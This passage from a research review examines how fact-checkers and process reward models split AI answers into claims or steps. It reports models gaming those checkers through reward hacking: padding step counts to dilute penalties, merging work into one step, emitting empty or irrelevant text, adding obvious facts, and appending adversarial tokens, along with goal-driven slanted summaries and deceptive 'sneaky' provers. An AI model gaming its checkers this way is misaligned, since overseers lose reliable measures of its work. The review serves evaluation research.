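|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | Single facts | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words | 54.57 | 54.63 | 54.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |

FActScore checks only a list of facts, and a shuffled summary yields much the same list as the original, so its result was almost inevitable. The same model did much better when it read the whole text, which preserves the evidence of the wrong order. But it could still miss that evidence, and it failed to rank the correct text first more than a third of the time.

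Zheng and colleagues built an evaluator, DoveScore, to restore some of what splitting removes. It separates descriptions (Amy's looks, for example) from events, checks each fact individually, checks the order of the events against the source, and combines the results in a weighted score. DoveScore scored more than 8 points higher than earlier methods that split texts. The best of those, AlignScore, averaged 56.63, so DoveScore does about as well as GPT-4o mini reading the whole text. DoveScore recovers only one relation between facts, their order in time, so it wouldn't help with the tax or the missing licence.

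MontageLie's false stories are artificial, because a model wrote them on request and kept every event intact. The language models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are probably much better at following a plot. But a stronger model wouldn't fix a method that checks isolated facts, because those facts don't include the order of events.

### True facts with a slant

In related tests of newer models, the facts are true and the problem lies in how a text selects or presents them. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4. Each summarised six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to enrol. The instructions stated the goal but didn't tell the models to hide or distort anything.

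The models rarely left out unfavourable facts, but they changed the order and wording. When given a goal, GPT-5.4 put favourable facts before unfavourable ones about 6 percentage points more often, and DeepSeek v4 in its thinking mode did so about 17 points more often. All 12 models used more favourable wording. Describing a maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900" would count as more favourable.

A checker with a list of the six facts would find nearly all of them in both summaries. If a program first reduced the slanted summary to plain claims, it might well drop the word "just", and the slant would be gone before anyone checked the claims. Giannouris and colleagues could measure the slant because they had a neutral summary of the same facts from the same model. They didn't test whether readers of the two summaries made different decisions.

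Misleading company reports are a harder case because the reader often lacks the facts that would reveal the problem. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses passages from real reports in cases where the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action over the accounts. Given only a passage of management's commentary, GPT-5.5 flagged 4% of the misleading passages, and the best model, a version of Qwen, flagged 24.5%.

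These rates may make the models look worse than they are. Some records may contain placeholder text where the researchers couldn't find a corrected report. Passages may also leave out the fact that makes them misleading, such as that the company recorded sales too early.

In a separate task with 34 items, the models were given management's explanation together with the original and corrected figures, and GPT-5.5 called every explanation misleading. Every item in both tasks was misleading, so neither result shows whether the models can recognise an honest report. But the large gap between the two results suggests that how often the models called an item misleading depended heavily on whether they could compare the explanation with the corrected figures.

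## When the answering model marks its own steps

In the budget example, moving a step boundary was enough to hide an error from the checker or expose it. Process reward models need step boundaries in every solution they score, and usually take them from the answering model's text. The answering model therefore influences how many steps there are and where each one ends, and training can change both.

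### How a scorer finds the steps

The simplest programs for finding steps split the text at blank lines or at labels such as "Step 1". Others look for tags. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) first trained their answering model on 113,000 solutions with a tag before and after every step, so that it would write the same tags itself. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) split the text at "###", a common heading mark, because their model already wrote it between steps.

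*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) ignores formatting and splits the answer where the answering model's next-token predictions were most uncertain. At each position, the model assigns a probability p to every possible token (a word or piece of a word). The entropy, −Σ p log p, is high when many tokens are about equally likely. Entropy often peaks at words such as "however" or "wait", where the reasoning may change direction. *PRPO* cuts at the five highest peaks that are at least ten tokens apart, which gives six parts.

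The answering model influences all of these methods. It writes the blank lines, labels and tags, and the entropy comes from its probabilities, which change during training. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that high-entropy tokens tend to gain entropy in training, so the peaks should stay easy to find. That evidence doesn't cover what would happen if a model could get more reward by moving the peaks. But because the number of cuts is fixed, the model can't create more parts by writing more marks, and a longer solution has longer parts.

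Where an answer is cut into steps can greatly affect the results of training. Ding and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with process rewards and a reward for the final answer. It solved 64.4% of the problems on a standard mathematics test when they cut at entropy peaks, 29.8% when they spaced the cuts evenly and 2.4% when they cut at random. Before training, the model had scored 49.8% with four worked examples in its prompt, so training with evenly spaced or random cuts apparently made it worse. The comparison covers only one model and one test.

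### The case for self-marking

Xiong and colleagues give the best evidence that a model can learn to mark useful steps. Under their rules, each step should have one purpose and follow a continuous line of reasoning. A new step begins when the work enters a new phase, for example when the model moves from solving an equation to checking the result. The marks must leave the original text unchanged.

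To teach these rules, the researchers had a model write 16 solutions to each of 20,000 mathematics problems and kept at most four correct ones per problem. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, made eight attempts at dividing each solution, and a filter removed any version that didn't reproduce the original text exactly. The researchers then fine-tuned the first model on the remaining versions to insert the marks as it wrote.

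Two models marked their own steps. The smaller one averaged 9.6 steps per solution when a program split its text at blank lines, and 6.0 when it marked the steps itself. The larger one went from 9.9 to 6.8. Accuracy barely changed. It rose from 44.2% to 44.7% for the smaller model and stayed at 73.3% for the larger.

Training a judge also takes less compute when there are fewer steps. To label a step as good or bad, Xiong and colleagues had the model finish the solution 16 times from that point and counted how often it reached the right answer. Even with fewer, larger steps, labelling for the larger model took about two weeks on eight A100 processors.

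The new steps improved some judges but not others. Xiong and colleagues trained judges on solutions split in each way, using two rules for labelling steps and two training methods. They tested the judges on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions in which human experts have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Each score combines a judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions.

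| How the judge learned | Labelling rule | Blank-line steps | Self-marked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, with reasons before each verdict | Any chance of success after the step | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasons before each verdict | Change in the chance of success | 31.0 | 36.2 |
| Imitating labelled examples | Any chance of success after the step | 27.5 | 27.2 |
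| Imitating labelled examples | Change in the chance of success | 23.9 | 24.1 |

The table shows that self-marked steps can make better training data. It does not test whether a judge finds more errors in a solution when the model that wrote it also marked the steps, because ProcessBench comes with its own step boundaries.

A second experiment did use the model's own marks. The judge checked each part as soon as the model finished it, and the model had up to five attempts to replace a rejected part. Average accuracy on two tests rose from 31.2% to 36.9% for the smaller model and from 57.4% to 63.3% for the larger.

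The training conditions favoured good step divisions. The example divisions came from another model and only from correct solutions, and the answering model never went through reinforcement learning on the judge's scores. Xiong and colleagues came closest to that with a single round of fine-tuning on the correct solutions whose parts had the highest average score. The model therefore had little opportunity to learn that dividing its steps differently would raise its scores.

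### Rewards for the share of correct steps

Reinforcement learning gives it that opportunity. Rahman and colleagues had a model write 16 solutions to each problem, scored them, and adjusted the model to make solutions like the higher-scoring ones more likely. One of their formulas was

reward = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y.

Here n is the number of steps, k is the number that the process reward model marks as correct, and y is 1 if the same model accepts the whole solution and 0 if it doesn't. A solution in the wrong format gets no reward. The formula does not use the true answer.

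Suppose the scorer rejects a solution because one of its five steps is wrong. The reward is 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the model splits the four correct steps into 19 and leaves the wrong one alone, the reward rises to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38, even though the solution has the same mistake and the same wrong answer.

A gain of 0.06 can have a large effect on training, even though it is small beside the 0.6 for an accepted solution, because the training method compares the 16 solutions with one another and divides the differences by their spread. If the scorer rejects all 16, and half earn 0.32 and half 0.38, the more finely divided half gets a training signal of +1 and the other half −1, the same as if their rewards had been 1 and 0. On problems too hard for the model, it could learn mostly to write more steps.

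During training, the average number of steps and the reward both kept rising. Rahman and colleagues show two solutions to a number-base problem, from training steps 80 and 270. Both reach the right answer, 70, but the earlier solution has 19 steps and the later one has 39. The later solution opens with a step saying that we need to understand the problem and the notation, which a checker could hardly mark wrong. It then uses three steps for a conversion that the earlier solution did in one.

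Step 29 of the longer solution also mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16, and the next two steps discard it. If the scorer detected this error, the penalty would be 0.4/39, or about 0.01, compared with about 0.02 in a solution of 19 steps. This formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared. Scores for factual text have a similar weakness, because a model can pad the text with trivial claims.

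The number of steps also grew under a formula that didn't directly reward the share of correct steps. The verdict on the whole solution set the size of the reward or penalty. An accepted solution earned credit only for steps marked correct, and a rejected one lost credit only for steps marked wrong. As solutions grew longer, the scorer had trouble judging them and marked few steps as wrong. More steps can therefore weaken the checking, as well as dilute the penalty for errors the scorer does find.

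These effects come from optimization and don't show that the model intended to hide errors. Training makes text more likely when it gets a higher reward, whether or not the model has any concept of a checker. A model that deliberately places an error where the checker is weakest is a separate and harder case.

### Rewards that favour one large step

Rahman and colleagues also tested a formula from earlier work that divides the reward for each step by the number of steps. A correct step earns 1/n and a wrong one −1/n, and the text of each step gets credit for that step and all later ones. In a solution with five correct steps, the credit is 1 for the first step, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the model puts the same text inside one pair of tags, all of it gets a credit of 1. (The training method then rescales these amounts.)

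The model learned to put whole solutions into a single step. The scorer still tried to split that step into smaller pieces, but it typically marked the first piece as correct, which was enough for the model to keep earning the reward. A checker that relied on the model's tags would have had only one large step to judge.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) saw the same collapse in a different set-up and found a different cause. Reinforcement learning usually compares a solution's reward with a baseline, such as the average reward of other solutions to the same problem. In one version, they subtracted the average reward per step from every step, so solutions with more steps lost more reward. If two solutions each earn a total of 0.5 and the baseline is 0.1 per step, a one-step solution keeps 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, while a five-step solution keeps 0.5 − 5 × 0.1 = 0. The model learned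 to write a single, extremely long step.

Cheng and colleagues avoided this with a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues tested a formula that also subtracts an average from each step before adding them up, so the same bias may have contributed to the collapse in their runs.

### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

*Stop Summation* mainly compares two ways of giving credit to a step. The usual way adds up the scores of that step and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues instead use a formula that gives nearly all the weight to the lowest score.

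A wrong solution in nine steps illustrates the difference. Its first three steps only plan the work. The scorer rated the planning highly and gave negative scores to most of the mistakes that followed. Adding up the scores gives the first step a credit of 2.54, even though the solution fails. Training then makes planning more likely and the attempt to solve the problem less likely, until the model plans without solving anything. Putting the weight on the low scores instead gives the first step a credit of −0.14.

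Adding up the scores also makes the result depend on how finely the model divides its work. In the rows below, a wrong solution contains one error, and a perfect scorer gives each correct step 1 and each wrong step −1. The text is the same in every row, and only the step marks change.

| Number of steps | Share correct | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 80% | 3 | −1 |
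| 20 | 95% | 18 | −1 |

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on the sum of the scores collapsed after 25 steps. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. Training on the lowest score remained stable for more than 200 steps and averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on known answers alone.

If a solution is scored by its lowest-scoring step, the model could score higher by merging steps, because each extra step is another place where a correct solution can be marked down. The "all must pass" rule has the same problem.

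Around training step 270, the model also began earning high scores without solving problems, by writing only "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The scorer judges each step without seeing what follows, so it couldn't detect that the remark was the entire answer. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the process reward model alone. Taking the lowest step score can limit the damage from added steps, but it can't penalize the model for leaving steps out.

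Adding known answers for 800 of the roughly 8,000 training problems prevented this failure and raised the average to 53.3%. But the protection depends on the final-answer check. In a run with a different model and doubled process rewards, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive responses at step 361, and training collapsed four steps later.

### Marks that disappear or multiply

The marks can also change for reasons that are harder to identify. Before training, 98.3% of solutions from Xiang and colleagues' model contained at least one heading mark, but after training with process rewards, many contained one or none.

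The judge scored the text up to each mark by comparing it with a reference solution. The reward for each part after the first was the change in score from the previous mark, and the reward for the first part was the first score minus the last. In a solution with only one part, the first score is also the last, so the reward is zero. If the model stops marking its steps, it therefore learns nothing from the judge's scores for that solution.

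Xiang and colleagues attribute the loss of headings to the length limit. A solution over 16,384 tokens received no reward, and solutions grew steadily longer during training until they hit the limit, then became much shorter. In a run without the limit, the model kept its headings. But that run used a different model, so the limit may not be the whole explanation. It's also unclear why a model would drop headings to save space, since they take up very few tokens.

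The training was still useful after the marks disappeared. After a second stage of training on final answers, the model solved 63.4% of the problems in the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 58.8% for a model trained only on final answers in both stages.

Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2026) give an example of the opposite effect in *Break the Block*. They work with diffusion language models, which write a block of text at a time instead of one token after another. Their model ends each block with a special marker, and they reward it for producing several blocks. The reward for K blocks is log(K + 1)/log(11), capped at 1, so the model earns 0.58 for three blocks and 1 for ten or more.

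Without such a limit, the model can get a higher reward by writing the marker after almost every word. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a short profit calculation in which markers separate the word "value" from the numbers 5000 and 5125. They don't report how often this happened. Their blocks are also units for writing text, not parts for a checker to verify. When they replaced their main reward with one for the number of valid blocks, accuracy on a mathematics test was 33.8%, slightly below the 34.2% from fixed-size blocks.

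### How to protect the step marks

A simple safeguard is to leave the number of steps out of the reward. Rahman and colleagues' scorer can check a solution step by step, but training uses only its verdict on the whole solution. Accuracy averaged 41.1% across three tests with this method, compared with 38% for training on known answers. The formula that used step verdicts to assign credit averaged 44.0%, so ignoring the steps lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

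A model can still trick a scorer that uses only the final verdict in other ways. When Rahman and colleagues didn't enforce a strict format, the model learned to add a second, unrelated problem that it could solve. When asked how many minutes a walk takes, it gave a wrong answer, then multiplied a small matrix correctly, and the scorer gave it a perfect reward. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

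Penalties for too many or too few steps might also help. Rahman and colleagues say that step counts went out of control in runs without step penalties. They never define the penalty, so we can't tell how large it has to be or whether it would also discourage useful detail. The cap in *Break the Block* is easier to assess, since the eleventh block earns nothing. But limiting the number of parts doesn't control where the answer is split.

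Another model can also redraw the boundaries. ProcessBench used solutions from 12 models, which used line breaks in different ways. It removed the original breaks and had another language model insert new ones before people looked for errors. The answering model then gains nothing by adding tags or blank lines. Xiong and colleagues' filter would be a useful addition, because a program can easily confirm that the second model changed only the marks. But the answering model still chooses the words, and new boundaries won't restore a premise it left out.

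ProcessBench used this method on finished solutions, so it didn't test how well the new boundaries would work if a model trained against them. Making the split too mechanical can also hurt results. Ding and colleagues found that evenly spaced and random cuts, which give the answering model the least influence, led to far worse results than cuts that followed the model's own uncertainty.

Changing the boundaries helps only if the scorer can detect errors. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on process reward models from two families, Skywork and Qwen. Rewording a solution or changing its length usually moved the score by less than 0.1, which is desirable. When the researchers paired a solution with the wrong question, the Skywork model usually lowered its score sharply, but the Qwen model mostly left it high. When they inserted false assumptions, the Qwen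 model rejected some solutions outright but missed the problem in many others.

They then searched for strings of tokens that would raise the score of a flawed solution. With 100 added tokens, the average score from the smallest Skywork model rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The score from a larger Skywork model rose from 0.29 to 0.35 at best, and the Qwen model's score fell.

Tiwari and colleagues think the Qwen model resisted because they used its lowest step score, but used the last step's score for the Skywork models. This explanation fits Cheng and colleagues' finding. However, the models were also trained differently, and the added tokens went in different places, so the comparison can't show how much of the resistance came from the scoring rule.

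The Qwen scorer was less reliable when a model trained against it. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model on competition problems using only scores from a process reward model. Rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and the researchers attribute about 43% of the increase to changes in style. Training against a Skywork scorer produced elaborate but faulty reasoning. With the Qwen scorer, the model learned to write very little, leaving few steps where the scorer could find an error.

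## When a separate model extracts the claims

A checker can give the finished text to another model and ask it to list the claims, instead of relying on step marks from the answering model. The answering model still influences that list through what it writes.

### From a text to a score

Most fact-checkers for long texts follow the outline of FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to grade biographies. A language model breaks each sentence of the text into short facts, guided by eight worked examples. The system then retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact, and a verifier decides whether they support it. The score, called factual precision, is the share of facts that are supported.

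Checking each extracted claim separately takes many small checks. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) reports that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, and that comparing each fact with five passages takes 130 to 205 checks.

Later systems changed individual stages. SAFE searches the web for evidence instead of Wikipedia. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and gives the extractor the neighbouring sentences as context. Other systems compare an answer with the documents the answering model worked from. In all of them, the answering model determines which facts the answer states, and it can include any number of easy ones.

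### Raising the score with obvious facts

A text that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times has perfect factual precision. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to exploit this. They wrote sample biographies in two styles, one made up of obvious facts and the other repeating easy facts and listing alternatives for uncertain ones. They used the samples to generate training texts and fine-tuned Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, on each style.

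| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with the CORE filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained on obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained on obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2's text scored much higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies, though it contained almost no information. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce a correct fact about someone before it can repeat it.

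Padding can also hide errors. In another test, Jiang and colleagues changed about half of the supported facts in ordinary biographies into false ones, then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals. For example, a text with ten true and ten false claims would score 50%, and adding 30 obvious true claims would raise its score to 80%.

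The CORE filter sits between the extractor and the verifier. It never keeps two claims if one follows from the other. For example, "Michael Collins was a pilot" follows from "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot", so only one of them can count. A set share of the claims it keeps must also follow from the sentences they came from. Among the selections that meet both conditions, the filter picks the one with the highest total weight, where the weight of a claim c is

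w(c) = −log P(c | H).

H is a list of statements that are true of nearly any subject of the same kind, such as "this person exists". A language model estimates P, the probability of the claim given H. The weight is large for a surprising claim and near zero for an obvious one, whose probability is near 1. The filter drops claims that follow from H.

The weights also stop a model from raising its score by listing every possibility. Suppose a model writes that a coin landed heads and tails on a single toss, and the extractor turns this into "the coin landed heads" and "the coin landed tails". One of the two must be true, so an impossible statement scores 50%. Each half has a probability of 1/2 and a weight of log 2, for a total of log 4. The combined claim has a probability close to zero, so its weight is much larger. Because the combined claim implies both halves, the filter can't keep it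 alongside them. The filter therefore keeps only the combined claim, and the text scores 0.

Jiang and colleagues don't claim that the filter prevents all gaming of the score, and their models learned to exploit FActScore, not CORE. A model could still pad a text with facts that are true, specific and relevant. For example, a complete list of a footballer's clubs would pass the filter and make a false accusation in the same biography count for less in the score.

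A stricter rule for combining claim scores can help. HallDetect, the system presented in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026), compares each claim with passages from a source document. A claim's score is the strongest support found in any passage minus the strongest contradiction. The system flags the whole text if any claim scores zero or below, so padding the text cannot offset a failed claim.

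Claims that the source doesn't mention are harder to catch. They score close to zero. If the score is slightly positive, the system takes the geometric mean of all the scores and flags the text when the mean is below 0.5. Suppose one unsupported claim scores 0.02 and every other claim scores 1. With five claims in total, the mean is 0.02^(1/5), or about 0.46, and the system flags the text. Adding five more supported claims raises the mean to about 0.68, and the text passes.

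### Claims that disappear or change

The extractor also makes mistakes. In tests for *CREDENCE*, four language models kept 94% to 100% of the names, dates and numbers in two sets of sentences, but as little as 82.4% in a set of news sentences. The measure relies on matching words, so some of these losses may be harmless rewordings. But leaving out a detail can make a false claim true. If a minister resigned in May, shortening "the minister resigned in March" to "the minister resigned" removes the error.

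Claims can also lose the context needed to understand them. *CREDENCE* gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein's work on special relativity and his later Nobel Prize. The second extracted claim begins with "He", so a verifier that sees only that claim can't identify the person. A simple rule can restore the name. Asking the language model to repair its own list is riskier because it may fix one claim and merge two others, so the system allows only one repair attempt.

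Very small claims can be hard to test even when nothing is missing. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* tested claims by turning each one into a question, asking a model the question several times, and treating inconsistent answers as a sign of error. The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" naturally leads to the question of what her profession was. But she was also a comedian, writer and presenter, so a model could give several different correct answers. The original sentence listed all her professions and would have led to a better question.

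Some extractors try to preserve the links between facts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes an extractor that identifies causes, time order, negation and other relations before it splits a sentence. This might help with stories like those in MontageLie, which present true events in a false order, but the extractor reads only a few sentences at a time.

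### Why a good audit can mislead

The audit of 410 claims mentioned earlier is encouraging for ordinary text. All but one of the claims were faithful, and only three were missing, less than 1% of the total. But the audit covered 15 answers, so up to a fifth of them may have lost a claim. This hardly affects a score that reports the share of true facts. Under an "all must pass" rule, however, an answer can pass because its only false claim was missed.

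The answers in that study were biographies and facts about subjects such as chemical elements and mountains, and the models that wrote them had no incentive to hide anything from the extractor. A model with such an incentive could exploit the rules that let extractors skip some sentences, which they need for normal text. Magomere and colleagues' extractor can mark a sentence as containing nothing verifiable or as impossible to understand out of context. The audited study left subjective claims out of its evaluation. These choices are sensible, since opinions can't be checked against Wikipedia. But if the budget answer included the sentence "Even after tax, 100,000 looks generous for this project," an extractor might discard it as an opinion, along with the false claim that the project is within budget.

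An audit of evasive text would have to start with text from a model that is rewarded when the extractor leaves out a false claim.

### Copying the words and hiding the evidence

An extractor may also correct a mistake without flagging the change. For example, the budget answer might give the supplier's quote as 27,000 including tax. If an extractor that has read the quotation writes "the supplier quotes 27,000 before tax", the verifier would confirm a claim the answer never made.

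To prevent this, *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the extractor the answer but not the evidence. The extractor must also keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". In the paper's example, a customer asks about a free trial and the answer says verification is not required, although the company's policy requires it. If the extractor dropped "not", the false claim would become a true one.

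An extractor that can't see the evidence can still alter claims using facts from its training. If an answer says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the extractor can change it to Canberra. Oukelmoun and colleagues therefore instruct their extractor to copy claims word for word. A simple program could enforce this by searching for each claim in the answer, so nobody would have to trust the extractor to copy accurately.

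Copying makes the problem of lost context worse, though. Oukelmoun and colleagues say their system's main weakness is pronouns separated from the names they refer to, which cause the verifier to report false contradictions. Replacing "he" with a name fixes this but changes the words, and the extractor may choose the wrong name. A compromise would be to copy the text and mark every inserted name, so that someone can check the insertions separately.

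Neither method helps when the answering model's own wording is the problem. A perfect copy would keep the double meaning of "price" in split A of the budget and wouldn't add a missing premise.

### Whether splitting improves the verdict

Extracting claims is worthwhile only if the list makes checking easier. Tang and colleagues tested this on ten datasets in which people had judged whether a document supported a claim, usually a single sentence. They split each claim into its facts, typically two to four, and accepted it only if the document supported all of them. GPT-4's average accuracy went from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the cost of the test rose from $107 to $212. For seven smaller checkers, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2.

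A good verifier can apparently check the claims in a sentence without a written list of them. One sentence in *MiniCheck* says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. In the source, the expert disagrees only about labour. The verifier has to identify the separate claim that experts disagree about weather, whether or not anyone has written it down.

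The result applies to short claims that come with the right document. Tang and colleagues note that a system may still need separate facts to search for evidence, and a list also shows the reader which part is wrong. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which splitting helped weak checkers more than strong ones. A current model probably needs splitting even less than GPT-4 did when checking one sentence.

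*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* examines in the most detail when splitting helps. Its main dataset has 399 rumours from Twitter, split into 1,169 parts, and people marked the evidence for each part in news articles. The gain mentioned earlier came from a test in which the model received the correct verdict on every part along with the matching evidence. A real checker doesn't have those verdicts. The table shows the F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, averaged over true and false rumours.

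| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 56.4% |
| Parts with their own evidence and correct verdicts | 62.7% |
| Parts with all the evidence repeated and correct verdicts | 58.7% |
| Parts with their own evidence, no verdicts | 54.9% |
| Parts with all the evidence repeated, no verdicts | 58.1% |

Without the verdicts, matching the evidence to each part gave slightly worse results than not splitting at all on one measure, but slightly better balanced accuracy (62.2% compared with 60.7%). On both measures, most of the gain seems to have come from the verdicts on which parts were true.

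On a smaller test set where a model supplied the verdicts, F1 was 59.6% with matched evidence and 43.4% with repeated evidence. Matching the evidence seems to limit the damage from wrong verdicts. The results don't clearly support the researchers' further conclusion that a verifier does less harm by abstaining than by guessing. A second verifier that abstained much more often led to a slightly lower F1 with matched evidence, 58.4%.

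Splitting looks more useful for whole answers. Oukelmoun and colleagues compared HallDetect on news summaries with a single check of the entire summary by the same verifier. The single check caught 51.7% of the summaries with errors, and HallDetect caught 96% to 100%. But only 58% to 64% of the summaries HallDetect flagged had errors, compared with 83.3% of those the single check flagged. HallDetect also searched the source in passages of five different sizes, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from splitting.

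Yu and colleagues likewise found that checking claims one at a time against short passages accounted for most of their system's improvement. On 408 answers, the system had an F1 score of 77.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best competing system, but it missed 28% of the answers with errors.

### Claims sized for the checker

The best number of facts to include in a claim may depend on which model checks it. Lu and colleagues measured a verifier's confidence as the difference between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama-3-8B was most confident about claims with one fact, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims with four.

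They then trained a small program to decide whether to split each claim in two, and whether to split the results again. The program uses a measure based on CORE's weights to estimate how much information each split removes. Training rewards it when the verifier's confidence rises. Before training, that confidence was closely correlated with accuracy (0.88).

Lu and colleagues trained a separate model to split claims and report an average accuracy gain of 12 percentage points, but only for claims from the search assistant Perplexity. They also tested three ways of prompting the verifier on ChatGPT's claims with two or four facts. In all six cases, the verifier was more confident than with FActScore's way of splitting, but in five it was less accurate. In one case, its confidence rose from 0.62 to 0.64 while its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 65.2%. Although the splitting model had not written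 these claims, training still taught it to make the verifier more confident without making it more accurate.

The reported gains and losses in accuracy may have more to do with how often the verifier rejected claims than with how well the claims suited it. Several methods that split claims more finely scored exactly 83.5% on ChatGPT's four-fact claims and 39.2% on Perplexity's. Those are also the shares of false claims in the two sets, so a verifier that rejected every claim would get the same scores. A finer split gives each claim more chances to fail, which raises accuracy when most claims are false and lowers it when most are true.

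Magomere and colleagues reward their extractor when the verifier reaches a correct verdict, rather than a confident one. Each sentence in their training data is labeled true or false, so they can compare the verifier's verdict with the label. A second model also scores each extracted claim against a checklist that includes keeping all the necessary qualifiers and adding nothing new.

### Comparing one extractor with another

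Magomere and colleagues also come closest to comparing decomposers directly. They had several extractors split answers that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot had already written. The table gives averages over six tests.

| Extractor | Claims per answer or passage | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's instructions | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| VeriScore's instructions | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| Lu and colleagues' program | 1.7 | 65.9% |
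| Magomere and colleagues' trained extractor | 8.1 | 71.8% |

The first two rows use the same extractor model and the same verifier, so the difference of about four points comes from the instructions alone. On multi-sentence ChatGPT passages, the difference was over 11 points, and FActScore's instructions produced 17.6 claims per passage while VeriScore's produced 5.8. Lu and colleagues' program is harder to compare because it kept its own verifier.

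So the choice of extractor can change the verdict on the same text. But none of these extractors was the model that wrote the answers. In the uncertainty study with the 410-claim audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash split answers from five models, including its own, but no other model split the same answers. To measure what changes when the answering model makes the split, a study would need to have both that model and an outside model split the same answers, then check both sets of claims with the same verifier. None of these studies does that. The comparison would also need some answers from a model trying to get a false claim accepted, since an honest model may split its own text very well.

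### Rewriting a solution for the checker

A separate model can also rewrite the whole solution in a form that a weak verifier can check more easily. A recent version of the prover-verifier game is based on this idea. The game is a training method in which one model learns to write convincing solutions and another learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

In the 2024 game by Kirchner and colleagues, a single model had to both find the answer and present it convincingly. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* recounts that this model solved about 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the legibility tax.

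The decoupled game uses one model to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions for the verifier. Researchers first train the solver to get answers right, then leave it unchanged. The second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions in one of two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's final answer and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it is given the true answer and must write a convincing solution that reaches a different one. The verifier learns from both kinds of text and scores each solution as a whole. Training alternates between the verifier and the translator, and the verifier also trains on deceptive solutions from earlier rounds.

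When the solver's answer is wrong, the faithful translator loses reward for being more convincing than average. This is possible because the researchers know the correct answers to the training problems.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%. A model trained in the researchers' version of the older game reached only 22.3%. The researchers note that this model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the gap. The translator only has to copy the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time, so the accuracy of the rewritten solutions should be close to the solver's.

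It is less clear whether the solutions became easier to check. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training to find arguments that fooled the verifier, which suggests that the verifier had improved. The faithful translator's solutions also became shorter and more structured. But no people evaluated the solutions, and the models were small and old. Llama-2-7B served as both solver and translator, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters.

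The researchers also prove that, at the game's equilibrium, the translator keeps every answer and the verifier accepts every correct solution and rejects every wrong one, however persuasive. The proof assumes that some available verifier can perfectly distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. A weak checker usually can't do this, and two rounds of training don't guarantee that the game reaches equilibrium.

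"Faithful" here means only that the final answer stays the same. If the solver reaches the right answer through a bad argument, the translator can replace the argument with a good one. That does no harm if the checker only needs to know whether the answer is right, but a checker who wants to know how the solver reasoned may be reading an argument the solver never made.

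## When the checker fixes the template in advance

An answering model has the least control over how its answer is split when the split is fixed before it answers. Computer programs are the strictest case, because a program determines every step of its own execution. A weak machine can use those steps to settle a dispute between two powerful machines.

### Halving a disputed computation

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes refereed delegation, in which a client sends the same program to several servers. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one server is honest. If the servers disagree, a referee, who can be the client, looks for the step where their computations diverge.

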